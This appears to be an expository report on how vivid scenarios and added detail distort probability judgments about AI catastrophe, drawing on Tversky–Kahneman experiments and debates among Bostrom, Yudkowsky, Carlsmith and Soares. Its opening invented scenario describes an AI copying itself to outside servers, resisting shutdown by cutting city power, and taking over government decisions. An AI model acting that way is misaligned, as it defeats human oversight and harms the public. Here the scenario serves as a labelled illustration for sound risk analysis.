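# How vivid examples and added detail distort judgments of AI risk

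## The question and where it came from

Existential risk from AI is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Nothing of the kind has happened, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. Most people first encounter the idea through a film about a robot war, an analogy, or a scenario, which describes a specific sequence of events leading to the outcome. Psychologists have found that such material can change how likely an event seems without changing how likely it is. It is an open question whether this happens with AI risk and, if so, whether it leads people to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

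One claim about AI risk can be put in two forms. The abstract form is that a capable AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend may take control from people. The other form is a scenario, invented for this report. In March 2031 a company named Tamarisk Labs puts its newest model in charge of its data centres. Training has taught the model to treat keeping its assigned jobs running as more important than almost anything else, which nobody at the company wanted or noticed. In June the model copies itself to rented servers in four countries. In September, when the engineers try to switch it off, the copies cut the power to two cities. By winter, ministers in a dozen capitals clear their decisions with the model.

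The second version is less likely than the first, though some readers will find it easier to believe because each step leads to the next and they can picture all of it. If the Tamarisk story comes true, so does the abstract claim, but the abstract claim could also come true through a different company, in a different year, or by a route nobody has written down. This is an instance of the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone.

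### What a story can change

People who discuss AI risk often state a p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. This is one form of perceived probability, the figure or rank a person gives for how likely an event is. A story can change a person's perceived probability, how worried they are, or how well they understand and remember the argument. It can have one of these effects without the others. Someone may put the chance of an AI takeover at 3% both before and after reading about Tamarisk Labs, but be more worried afterward. Someone else may learn to explain why a system might resist being switched off, and decide the argument is weak now that they understand it.

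In this report, a story distorts judgment when it changes the judged probability by more or less than the information in the story warrants. Some change may be warranted, because a scenario can teach people things. A reader who had assumed that an AI system sits on one machine, which somebody can unplug, learns something relevant from the June episode and probably ought to raise their estimate of the risk a little. If the estimate triples, most of the rise is distortion, but it is also distortion if the reader accepts the point and doesn't change the estimate at all.

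In practice nobody can say exactly how much a given story should change an estimate, but a story that carries no information should not change it at all. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment that used such a story. The experimenters told some subjects that a group of 100 professionals contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. With no other information, subjects correctly put the chance that a member of the group was an engineer at 0.7 or 0.3. They also read about Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. The experimenters had written this description to reveal nothing about his profession. Both sets of subjects put the chance that Dick was an engineer at 0.5, so the description lowered one estimate by 20 percentage points and raised the other by 20. Uninformative detail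 can therefore lead people to disregard what they already knew, and whether it makes an event seem more or less likely depends on what that was.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the result to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a type or a familiar kind of story. Their best-known example is Steve, a shy, helpful and tidy man with a passion for detail. People think he is likely to be a librarian because he resembles one, and give little thought to how many more farmers there are than librarians. A machine that turns on its makers also fits a familiar kind of story, and a reader may mistake that fit for evidence.

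The other mental shortcut is the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely or frequent something is by how easily instances come to mind. Most people guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, when the reverse is true, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Tversky and Kahneman also applied the idea to imagined events. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* refers to the availability of "instances or scenarios", which people use to judge the plausibility of a particular development. Only this wider version applies to AI catastrophe, because people can think of many scenarios for one but no past instances.

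Vividness is how concrete, emotionally engaging and easy to picture a message is. A vivid message may come to mind more easily later, which would make vividness a cause of availability, but this hypothesis about readers has to be tested separately.

Tversky and Kahneman thought both heuristics were quite useful in general, and compared them to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This mostly works because distant things do look less sharp, but haze makes objects seem farther away than they are, and very clear air makes them seem nearer. If judgments of the future work the same way, a vividly described catastrophe will seem too close and a vaguely described one too remote, and the same person could make both errors.

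### How the worry entered writing on global risks

The idea that stories mislead people about catastrophe is almost as old as the modern literature on existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined these as risks that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His entry on badly programmed superintelligence, a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, has both of the forms described above. He first makes the bare claim that its makers might by mistake give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. He then describes a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

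Later in the same paper, Bostrom proposed a "good-story bias". If films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, he reasoned, people will overrate the futures that make good stories. He asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and no other civilization replaces it. Nobody makes that film because it would be no fun to watch, so the possibility seems far-fetched, although it may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off robot warriors. Anyone who accepts the premise should shift some probability from exciting hypotheses to boring ones. Bostrom thought this might also raise the overall probability of existential disaster.

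Applied to AI, his correction lowers the probability of a long war between people and robots, and raises that of a takeover too quick or too quiet to make a story. The argument doesn't determine which change is larger.

Bostrom offered no experiment. He called the psychology of risk perception a messy field and its data on biased estimates ambiguous, and he warned that even firm findings about how people judge personal risks would not carry over easily to extinction. He took the danger seriously despite the bias. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster from all causes below 25%, and he placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth in a rough ranking of sudden ways intelligent life could end.

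Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for some years, took up the theme in two short essays in 2007. *Burdensome Details* is about added detail in general. Yudkowsky argues that each new detail necessarily makes a scenario less probable but can make it sound more plausible, because readers average the plausibility of the parts when they should add up the improbabilities. He measures improbability in bits, where each bit halves the chance. A claim with a one in two chance has one bit of improbability, and a claim with a one in sixteen chance has four. Together they have five bits, or a one in thirty-two chance (assuming the second claim is no likelier given the first). A reader who averages puts the pair somewhere between the two, so the stronger claim makes the weaker one seem more plausible.

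His remedy is to ask how anyone knows each detail of the story. If a futurist describes a nanotechnological war that begins when China breaks a control agreement, the listener should ask why it is China. His evidence comes from laboratory studies of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging "A and B" more probable than A, and none of those studies concerned AI.

The second essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), begins with Yudkowsky's complaint that more than half the time when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first response mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought people treated *The Terminator* as a historical case, something that had happened once on a planet rather like this one and might happen again, even though they did not believe it. "The movie is not believed, but it is available," he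 wrote. Nobody who had seen it hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day of its nuclear war.

He also objected that a story has to pick one version of the future. A novelist cannot write that the hero carried a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A discussion that starts from a story therefore starts from the future the story picked. People ask whether the machines will be like the ones in *The Matrix* and who would win, and they skip asking which possibilities deserve attention. He also thought that films gave the discussion an air of entertainment. If he was right, familiar fiction could make people take AI risk less seriously, which is the opposite of the effect that critics of alarming stories usually have in mind.

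A year later, in the book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Yudkowsky collected a dozen or so findings from psychology and considered how each might affect judgments about catastrophe. Several suggest that people will underestimate the danger. Humanity has never gone extinct, so no example comes to mind. People on flood plains seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and Yudkowsky expected people to judge larger dangers the same way. Extinction could also happen in many ways, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will occur.

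The chapter also applies the argument about detail to reassuring stories. Suppose somebody says that nanotechnological war is no threat because a UN commission will develop the technology first, stop it from spreading until a defensive shield is ready, and keep things that way indefinitely. This prediction fails if any one of its parts fails, and its specificity can make people feel safer than they should. The same is true of a detailed account of how AI development will go well, so a reader who discounts the Tamarisk story for its details has to discount the optimistic account for its details too.

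Yudkowsky included himself among the people who had made such errors. He had once said there was a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, and by 2008 he called the statement "complete gibberish". He also warned against using research on bias to attack opponents. How fast a machine's abilities can grow is a technical question that an accusation of bias does not settle, and someone who finds a bias behind every unwelcome argument only gets better at ignoring other people's arguments.

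Yudkowsky wrote that he kept to general psychology because no experimental literature specific to existential risks yet existed, and he thought there should be one. He and Bostrom both took AI risk seriously, yet they supplied most of the arguments that people now use to question vivid accounts of it. Neither of them tested whether a story changes anybody's estimate of AI risk. They relied on laboratory results about other subjects and a reasonable guess that those results would transfer.

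In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Zoé Roy-Stang and Jim Davies set out to extend Yudkowsky's chapter, focusing only on AI. They expect errors in both directions. People may see AI as more dangerous just after watching a film in which killer robots destroy the world, and as less dangerous just after watching one about benevolent machines. Repeated headlines about extinction, or repeated assurances from companies that their products are safe, could also persuade people regardless of the evidence.

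Their example of the conjunction fallacy concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than the average human in nearly every domain. Someone might think it more likely that "company Z" will build AGI than that anyone will. A government that made this mistake might regulate company Z and no other developer. The example shows that a wrong ranking of likelihoods can cause harm even when everyone's overall level of concern is right.

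Roy-Stang and Davies reviewed literature and ran no experiments. They chose biases that seemed relevant to AI and dropped those for which they found weak evidence or no meaningful example, so their paper is better read as a list of hypotheses than as a finding that people make these errors about AI. They acknowledge this and suggest tests, such as asking people about "AGI will be created by Meta this century" and "AGI will be created this century", or giving people articles that cite fictional or real AI failures and comparing their later decisions. In his 2007 essays, Yudkowsky reasoned that if glimpsing a single word can sway a probability estimate, a two-hour film must do far more. Roy-Stang and Davies are more careful on this point. By 2025 some well-known findings about the unconscious influence of social cues had failed to replicate, and they note the controversy. The failed replications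 weaken the inference from words to films, but they don't show that films have no effect.

### The case for examples

Many people who work on AI risk think, by contrast, that the subject has too few stories. The user clifford.banes (2024) made this case in *Seeking Tangible Examples of AI Catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good with limited resources. The writer was sympathetic to the idea that AI risk is a top priority but struggled to picture a catastrophe. The writer also reported, from conversations with colleagues, friends and family, that the lack of vivid, concrete examples kept many people from caring more, and asked for examples of about 500 words each. This is one person's impression, but others evidently share it. *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, a topic page on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on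 making AI systems pursue intended goals, collects stories of catastrophe and presents them as a way to make abstract risks more tangible and relatable.

A reader made an early version of the argument in a comment on *Burdensome Details*. Detailed scenarios, the commenter wrote, usually mean that something like this will happen, not exactly this. The commenter argued that many people have trouble with abstract thinking. If they hear a general warning about reckless experiments, they will either connect it to nothing or imagine something quite different from what the speaker meant, whereas *Frankenstein* gets the point across even though it could never come true as written. The commenter conceded that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the claim.

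On this view the conjunction rule is irrelevant, because nobody is offering the story as a forecast. That is a fair reply to a critic who multiplies together the probabilities of a parable's details, but it does not answer Bostrom, who worried about how stories get selected. The forum post aimed for examples in which the AI is strong but has clear limits, so that readers who doubt AGI will ever arrive would find the story easier to believe. The most believable catastrophe need not be the most probable one. Ben Eisenpress (2024) acknowledges a similar choice in *Catastrophic AI Scenarios*, a page of examples for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The page offers a few cases where the danger is already visible, and Eisenpress tells readers that these are not necessarily the most likely risks. Readers may not keep that warning in mind when they later estimate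 a probability.

The two views make different predictions, but both could be right. A story could help someone understand and remember an argument while also making their probability estimate too high or too low. The sections below test both views, starting with what probability theory requires when someone compares a detailed scenario with a bare claim.

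## What probability theory says about detailed scenarios

People can use probability theory to check whether two of their estimates contradict each other and to work out how far a story should move an estimate. They cannot use it to determine how likely an AI takeover is. The percentages in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates of AI risk.

### What each added step costs

The conjunction rule follows from the way probabilities combine. For any two events,

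P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where P(B given A) is the chance of B in the cases where A happens. That chance is at most 1, so the product cannot exceed P(A). Adding B costs nothing only if B is certain to follow from A.

The Tamarisk story has about six steps, from the handover of the data centres to the ministers deferring to the model. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26%. Adding a seventh step with a 90% chance, in which the copies threaten further blackouts, lowers the probability of the whole story to 24%.

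A reader commenting on *Burdensome Details* suggested that people who misjudge the probability of A and B together may be working out P(B given A) instead. For example, if a rogue model has already blacked out two cities, ministers are quite likely to give in to it. Someone who has just read about the blackout may report that high probability as the chance of the whole story, without considering how likely the blackout was.

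### One route and every route

An improbable story can have a probable ending. Suppose there are twenty routes to catastrophe, no two of which can both happen, and each has a 1% chance. Any one story about it is 99% likely to be false, yet the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A critic who proves that one of the routes is impossible has lowered the total only to about 19%. (If the routes were independent and could happen together, the total would be 18%, because some futures would contain more than one.)

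The total risk still depends on how likely each route is. Twenty routes with a one in ten thousand chance each add up to only 0.2%, so having many ways for things to go wrong does not by itself make the risk high. The routes may also share a step. If all twenty require the system to copy itself out of its makers' servers, reliably preventing that removes the risk from all of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step does not automatically support a whole pathway, and that blocking a step lowers the risk from that pathway. Conclusions about overall risk, it argues, also require examining the alternative routes and the vulnerabilities they share.

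One way to avoid missing a pathway is to start from categories that cover every case. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by whether there was an intent to kill and, if so, whether it belonged to states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. With the unintended cases, this makes five pathways. Humanity has to avoid all five to survive, but this is a tautology, as they say, and a complete list doesn't show that any of the pathways is likely.

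A scenario can mislead even a reader who accepts every step of it. If the writer picks the most likely option at each point, the result is the most likely single path, but the future will probably not follow it. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of going as described, whatever happens at the others. The chance that all six go as described is 26%, far higher than the chance of any other single path. But there is a 74% chance that at least one step goes differently, and a 39% chance that exactly one does, because the difference could occur at any of the six steps.

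The same thing happens with dates. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each year until it happens, the most likely single year is the first. The second has only a 9% chance, because the event may already have happened. But the total chance that it has happened doesn't pass 50% until the seventh year. A story that puts the event in its most likely year therefore puts it much earlier than the forecast's median. This difference later caused an argument about the scenario AI 2027.

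### When a story is evidence

Stories are still worth considering, because they can address the doubt that any workable route to catastrophe exists. Critch and Tsimerman tell theirs mainly because people in debates about AI policy keep asking "but how?", and someone who asks that may have this doubt.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a workable route to catastrophe exists, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if one does. The reader's estimate of the risk is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. Now suppose the reader comes across a convincing story about such a route. The chance that someone would have written one is 90% if a route exists and 60% if none does, since a good writer can hide a gap in the plot. Out of 1,000 cases like this, 300 have a route, and 270 of those have a convincing story. Of the 700 without a route, 420 also have a convincing story. A route therefore exists in 270 of the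 690 cases with a story, or 39%, so the reader's estimate of the risk rises from 6% to 0.39 × 0.2, or 7.8%.

That is a modest change for a story the reader found convincing, because such a story is only 1.5 times as likely if a route exists as if none does. If a writer were equally likely to produce a convincing story either way, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate should stay at 6%, however gripping the story is. A story that is hard to write unless it is true should raise the estimate much more. Suppose specialists in computer security have tried to find the flaw, and a story would survive their scrutiny with probability 0.6 if a route exists but only 0.1 if none does. The belief in a route then rises to 72% and the risk to 14.4%.

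The blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes a stricter view in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He complains that the book often presents a parable or an analogy and then treats the conclusion as certain. In his view, a story should only persuade a reader that something is logically possible. He is right that no story justifies near certainty, but the reader in the example never thought catastrophe was logically impossible and still had reason to raise the estimate a little.

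If a convincing story counts as evidence of risk, a failed search for one must count as evidence against it. In the first example, a failed search would lower the probability that a route exists from 30% to about 10%, and the risk to 1.9%. Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a partial failure of this kind in an exchange with Soares, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He found that stories in which an AI gains a decisive advantage became harder to tell when he left out nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking ability. He added that the biggest danger may plausibly lie in things nobody can think of yet. To the extent he is right about that, failing to think of a story is only weak evidence of safety.

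### Carlsmith's six premises

People who take the conjunction rule seriously can make the opposite error and estimate too low a probability. The best-known case in the AI debate concerns Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He split one kind of catastrophe into six premises, estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the estimates. He had in mind systems that make plans, understand what gaining power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy.

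Soares later put his own rough numbers on the same premises, as did a group of superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting nearer-term events) recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment. Carlsmith reported the superforecasters' figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise (by 2070, given the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters (median) |
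|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
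| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he was thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. He also felt that his whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

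The breakdown shows where people disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They doubted that a disaster would grow into a permanent loss of control, and many doubted that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, a question Carlsmith considers largely philosophical. Anyone who counts permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe by definition can drop that premise, which raises the superforecasters' product to 0.5%.

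### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought Carlsmith's method made an error that Yudkowsky had already named the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit it when they split an outcome into many required steps, underestimate the chance of each, and multiply those chances to get a probability that is too low. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an online account of the idea, uses the example of a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

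Yudkowsky saw three problems with the method. Forecasters underestimate how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened. They also treat avoidable stages as necessary. Silver's sixth stage was a convention fight, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates in the fifth. Finally, people prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can push the product toward zero. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. One famous failure is weak evidence for that, because staged forecasts that gave long odds to a candidate who then lost attract no attention. The case better supports his narrower point that forecasters underestimate how much they would update.

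That failure can make a large difference. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI developers are careless, and each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 95% chance. In the other, they are careful, and each step has a 5% chance. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%, but the correct answer is 37%. Using 50% throughout ignores the evidence from earlier steps. Once the first step has happened, the world is probably the careless one, so the second step has a chance of about 90% and the later ones about 95%.

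Soares argued that something like this had happened to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method. Soares's own estimate was also lower with all six premises (69%) than with a three-premise version of the argument (77%), and he thought both figures were too low. But that 8-point gap cannot explain the difference between 77% and 5%. Soares acknowledged that he and Carlsmith disagreed substantially about AI itself. As the table shows, he gave 90% to the premise about building safe systems, while Carlsmith gave it 40%.

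Carlsmith had anticipated much of the criticism. He warned in his report that forecasters may not fully take the earlier premises as given, that more premises tend to produce a lower number, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. He therefore treated 5% as a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit the premises. He also tried the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If using more premises had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one. But this is a weak test, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six premises.

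His main reply was that some outcomes do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. A forecaster who refuses to break such an outcome into steps will not get a better answer. By the conjunction rule, multiplying the probabilities of any number of steps gives the exact probability that all of them happen, provided that each probability is correct given that the earlier steps happened. The fallacy comes from using wrong probabilities, or from mistaking the probability of one route to an outcome for the probability of the outcome.

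Soares thought the better check was to write survival as a list of requirements too. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Soares did not endorse those numbers. He used them to show that an outcome tends to look unlikely when it has to meet every requirement on a list. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that Carlsmith asked how humanity might avoid catastrophe when he could have asked how it would reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. Carlsmith replied to Soares that people might survive without meeting all three requirements, so the survival list also leaves out alternative routes, in this case to safety.

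Bentham's Bulldog's review renewed the argument. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods work if it doesn't, 60% that near misses lead people to shut the systems down if those methods fail, and 20% that the AI could not defeat humanity even then. Catastrophe requires all five protections to fail, so he multiplies 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 and gets 2.6%. He states that each figure assumes the earlier protections have failed, and he separately estimates about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through deliberate use.

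Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that calling the figures conditional does not make them so. He objected in particular to Bentham's Bulldog's appeal to general uncertainty about each step, and showed that the same habit can also produce a high estimate of doom. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing about 2093 decides that a 99% chance of survival feels reasonable for that year and every other. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then 37%, so this person has arrived at a 63% chance of doom without knowing anything about AI. The 99% figure was careless because a world that has already survived superintelligence for 67 years has probably learned to live with it.

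### Adding routes without inflating the total

A forecaster can correct for missing routes by estimating them separately and adding them up, but small errors accumulate here too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post by the user TFD, describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. Someone who slightly overestimates each of many routes can end up with a total that is far too high. Suppose the twenty routes from the earlier example each have a 0.25% chance, but a forecaster rounds them all up to 1% because anything lower feels overconfident. The total becomes 20% instead of 5%. TFD thinks people rarely do this sum explicitly. More often they just call the case for something disjunctive, meaning that any of several routes would be enough, and the overestimate stays hidden.

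Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, combine multiplication and addition. Both are economists, and their subject is transformative AI, which performs every economically valuable task better than people do. In their model such AI arrives with probability p<sub>1</sub> and takes over the most important decisions with probability p<sub>2</sub>. Its goals are then at odds with human flourishing from the start with probability p<sub>3</sub>. If its goals are good at first, they may still go wrong later, and p<sub>4</sub> is the probability that the system cannot correct them. The model therefore has two routes to doom:

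p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>

The AI's goals are either bad at the start or not, so no future can follow both routes, and their probabilities can be added without counting any future twice. Growiec and Prettner put numbers into the formula for nine named outlooks. Four appear here, with each route calculated separately.

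| Outlook | p<sub>1</sub> | p<sub>2</sub> | p<sub>3</sub> | p<sub>4</sub> | Bad goals from the start | Goals go wrong later | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9% | 10.5% | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8% | 7.2% | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.38% |

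The economists chose these stage values as illustrations, so that the totals would be near the p(doom) figures of well-known people and groups. They warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. The table is therefore not evidence that any of the totals is right, but it does show how much leaving out a route can lower an estimate. In the second row, a forecaster who considered only AI with bad goals from the start would report 9%, less than half the total. The model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so Growiec and Prettner expect the full risk to be higher.

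The first two rows have almost the same total, but people who held those two views should react differently to news. If transformative AI arrived tomorrow, the agnostic's estimate should double to about 38%, because the agnostic had given it only a 50% chance of arriving within the period. The estimate in the second row should not change, because it already assumed that such AI would arrive. A story that makes its arrival more believable should likewise raise only the agnostic's estimate.

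## Experiments on added detail

The best-known test of whether people follow the conjunction rule concerns an imaginary woman named Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Under the conjunction rule, the longer statement cannot be more probable. Yet 89% of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics and 85% of 32 doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory ranked it higher.

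These people saw both statements, which makes this a within-subjects design. Tversky and Kahneman also ran the test with a between-subjects design, in which different people see different versions, and the average ranks were about the same. This surprised them, because they had expected people who saw both statements to notice the overlap and correct themselves.

They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to follow the rule. When they cut the list to the two statements that mattered, 85% of 142 students still chose the longer one. When they asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56% of 60 students chose the longer one. The error rate was lowest, at 36%, among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated both statements on a scale.

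Almost everybody ranked the statements correctly when told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, without the rest of her description. Adding a detail therefore does not always make an event seem more likely. It did when people read the full description, because feminism fits that description and working in a bank does not.

### Forecasts with a cause attached

Some of the other items in the same paper were about future events, as AI scenarios are. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events that might happen in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. Some people judged an outcome alone, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. Everyone estimated probabilities on a nine-point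 scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Judged by | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

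The figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they affect an ordinary average. In every row the more specific event received the higher estimate, and the differences were statistically significant.

Adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, but raised it by only a third of a percentage point. For a reader who puts AI risk at 5%, tripling the estimate would take it to 15%, while adding a third of a point would barely change it. The experiment cannot show which kind of increase to expect from a scenario about AI, because all its outcomes seemed very unlikely to begin with.

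The experiment also cannot show which group of forecasters was wrong. Nobody judged both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The group that read about Poland may have estimated too high, or the other group may have estimated too low because an invasion of Poland did not occur to them. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people overestimate events that fit a familiar type or come easily to mind, underestimate events that don't, or do both. The United States and the Soviet Union did not break off relations in 1983, but a single year's outcome cannot show whether 0.14% or 0.47% was the better estimate. Likewise, if people who read an AI scenario give higher estimates than people who read only the bare claim, the scenario may have misled its readers, or the others may have overlooked a real danger.

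### Why a cause raises the estimate

Tversky and Kahneman thought the added event worked because it offered a believable cause. To test this, they asked 115 students about Mr. F., who was chosen at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia. Of these students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Another 90 students read a version in which Mr. F. had had the heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr. G., was over 55. The added fact was just as likely as before, but it no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

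Adding a motive can have the same effect. In another item, police are investigating John P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling. Some students judged how likely it was that he had killed one of his employees, and others how likely it was that he had done so to stop the employee talking to the police. Only 23% of the students who read the shorter version ranked the killing as more likely than John P. being a drug addict, another possibility on the list. When the motive was included, 50% did. From several such problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive tends to raise the estimate when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind anyway. They suspected that the effect was smaller in the oil example than in the Poland one because a large fall in oil use already makes people think of higher prices.

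If the same holds for AI scenarios, the name Tamarisk Labs and the date March 2031 should make little difference to how likely the story seems. The engineers' attempt to switch the system off should matter most, because it gives the copies a reason to cut the power. The effect should also be smaller for readers who already know the argument that an AI system might resist being switched off. The heart attack and murder items suggest these predictions but do not test them.

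Tversky and Kahneman proposed that adding a cause makes the whole combination seem likelier because people find it natural to judge how likely the effect is if the cause happens, and this higher figure pulls up their estimate for the two together. The commenter on *Burdensome Details* made a similar suggestion, that people report the probability of B given A. But people do not simply substitute that probability for the probability of both. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack, the average answer was 59%, while people who made the conjunction error in the original problem gave an average of 45% for men who were over 55 and had also had a heart attack.

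One of the results also counts against Yudkowsky's explanation that readers average the plausibility of the parts. Students read about Peter, a runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4:06. Of 96 students, 48% thought he was more likely to run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish in under 4 minutes than to do each of those things considered separately. An average of the two plausibilities could not be higher than both. Averaging may still explain some conjunction errors, especially when people start from numerical probabilities.

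A detail can also raise an estimate because it fits a person's character, even if it doesn't cause anything. In October 1980, when the tennis champion Björn Borg seemed nearly unbeatable, 72% of 93 people thought he was more likely to lose the first set of a Wimbledon final but win the match than to lose the first set. Details that clash with a person's character lower estimates. Participants who had read about Bill, a dull man with a talent for mathematics, thought it quite likely that he was bored by music, but unlikely that he was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby. Adding a step that seems out of character for a company or a government may therefore make a scenario less convincing.

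### What people may have meant by their answers

Critics of these experiments argue that many participants reasonably understood the question differently than intended. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by rewriting it as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of 75 students still rated the longer statement as more likely. Doctors ranking a patient's possible symptoms also rated a pair of symptoms as more probable than the less typical one alone. Afterward, 60 of the 62 doctors asked said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one. The objection doesn't apply to the Poland result, because forecasters who judged the break in relations alone never saw the version with the invasion.

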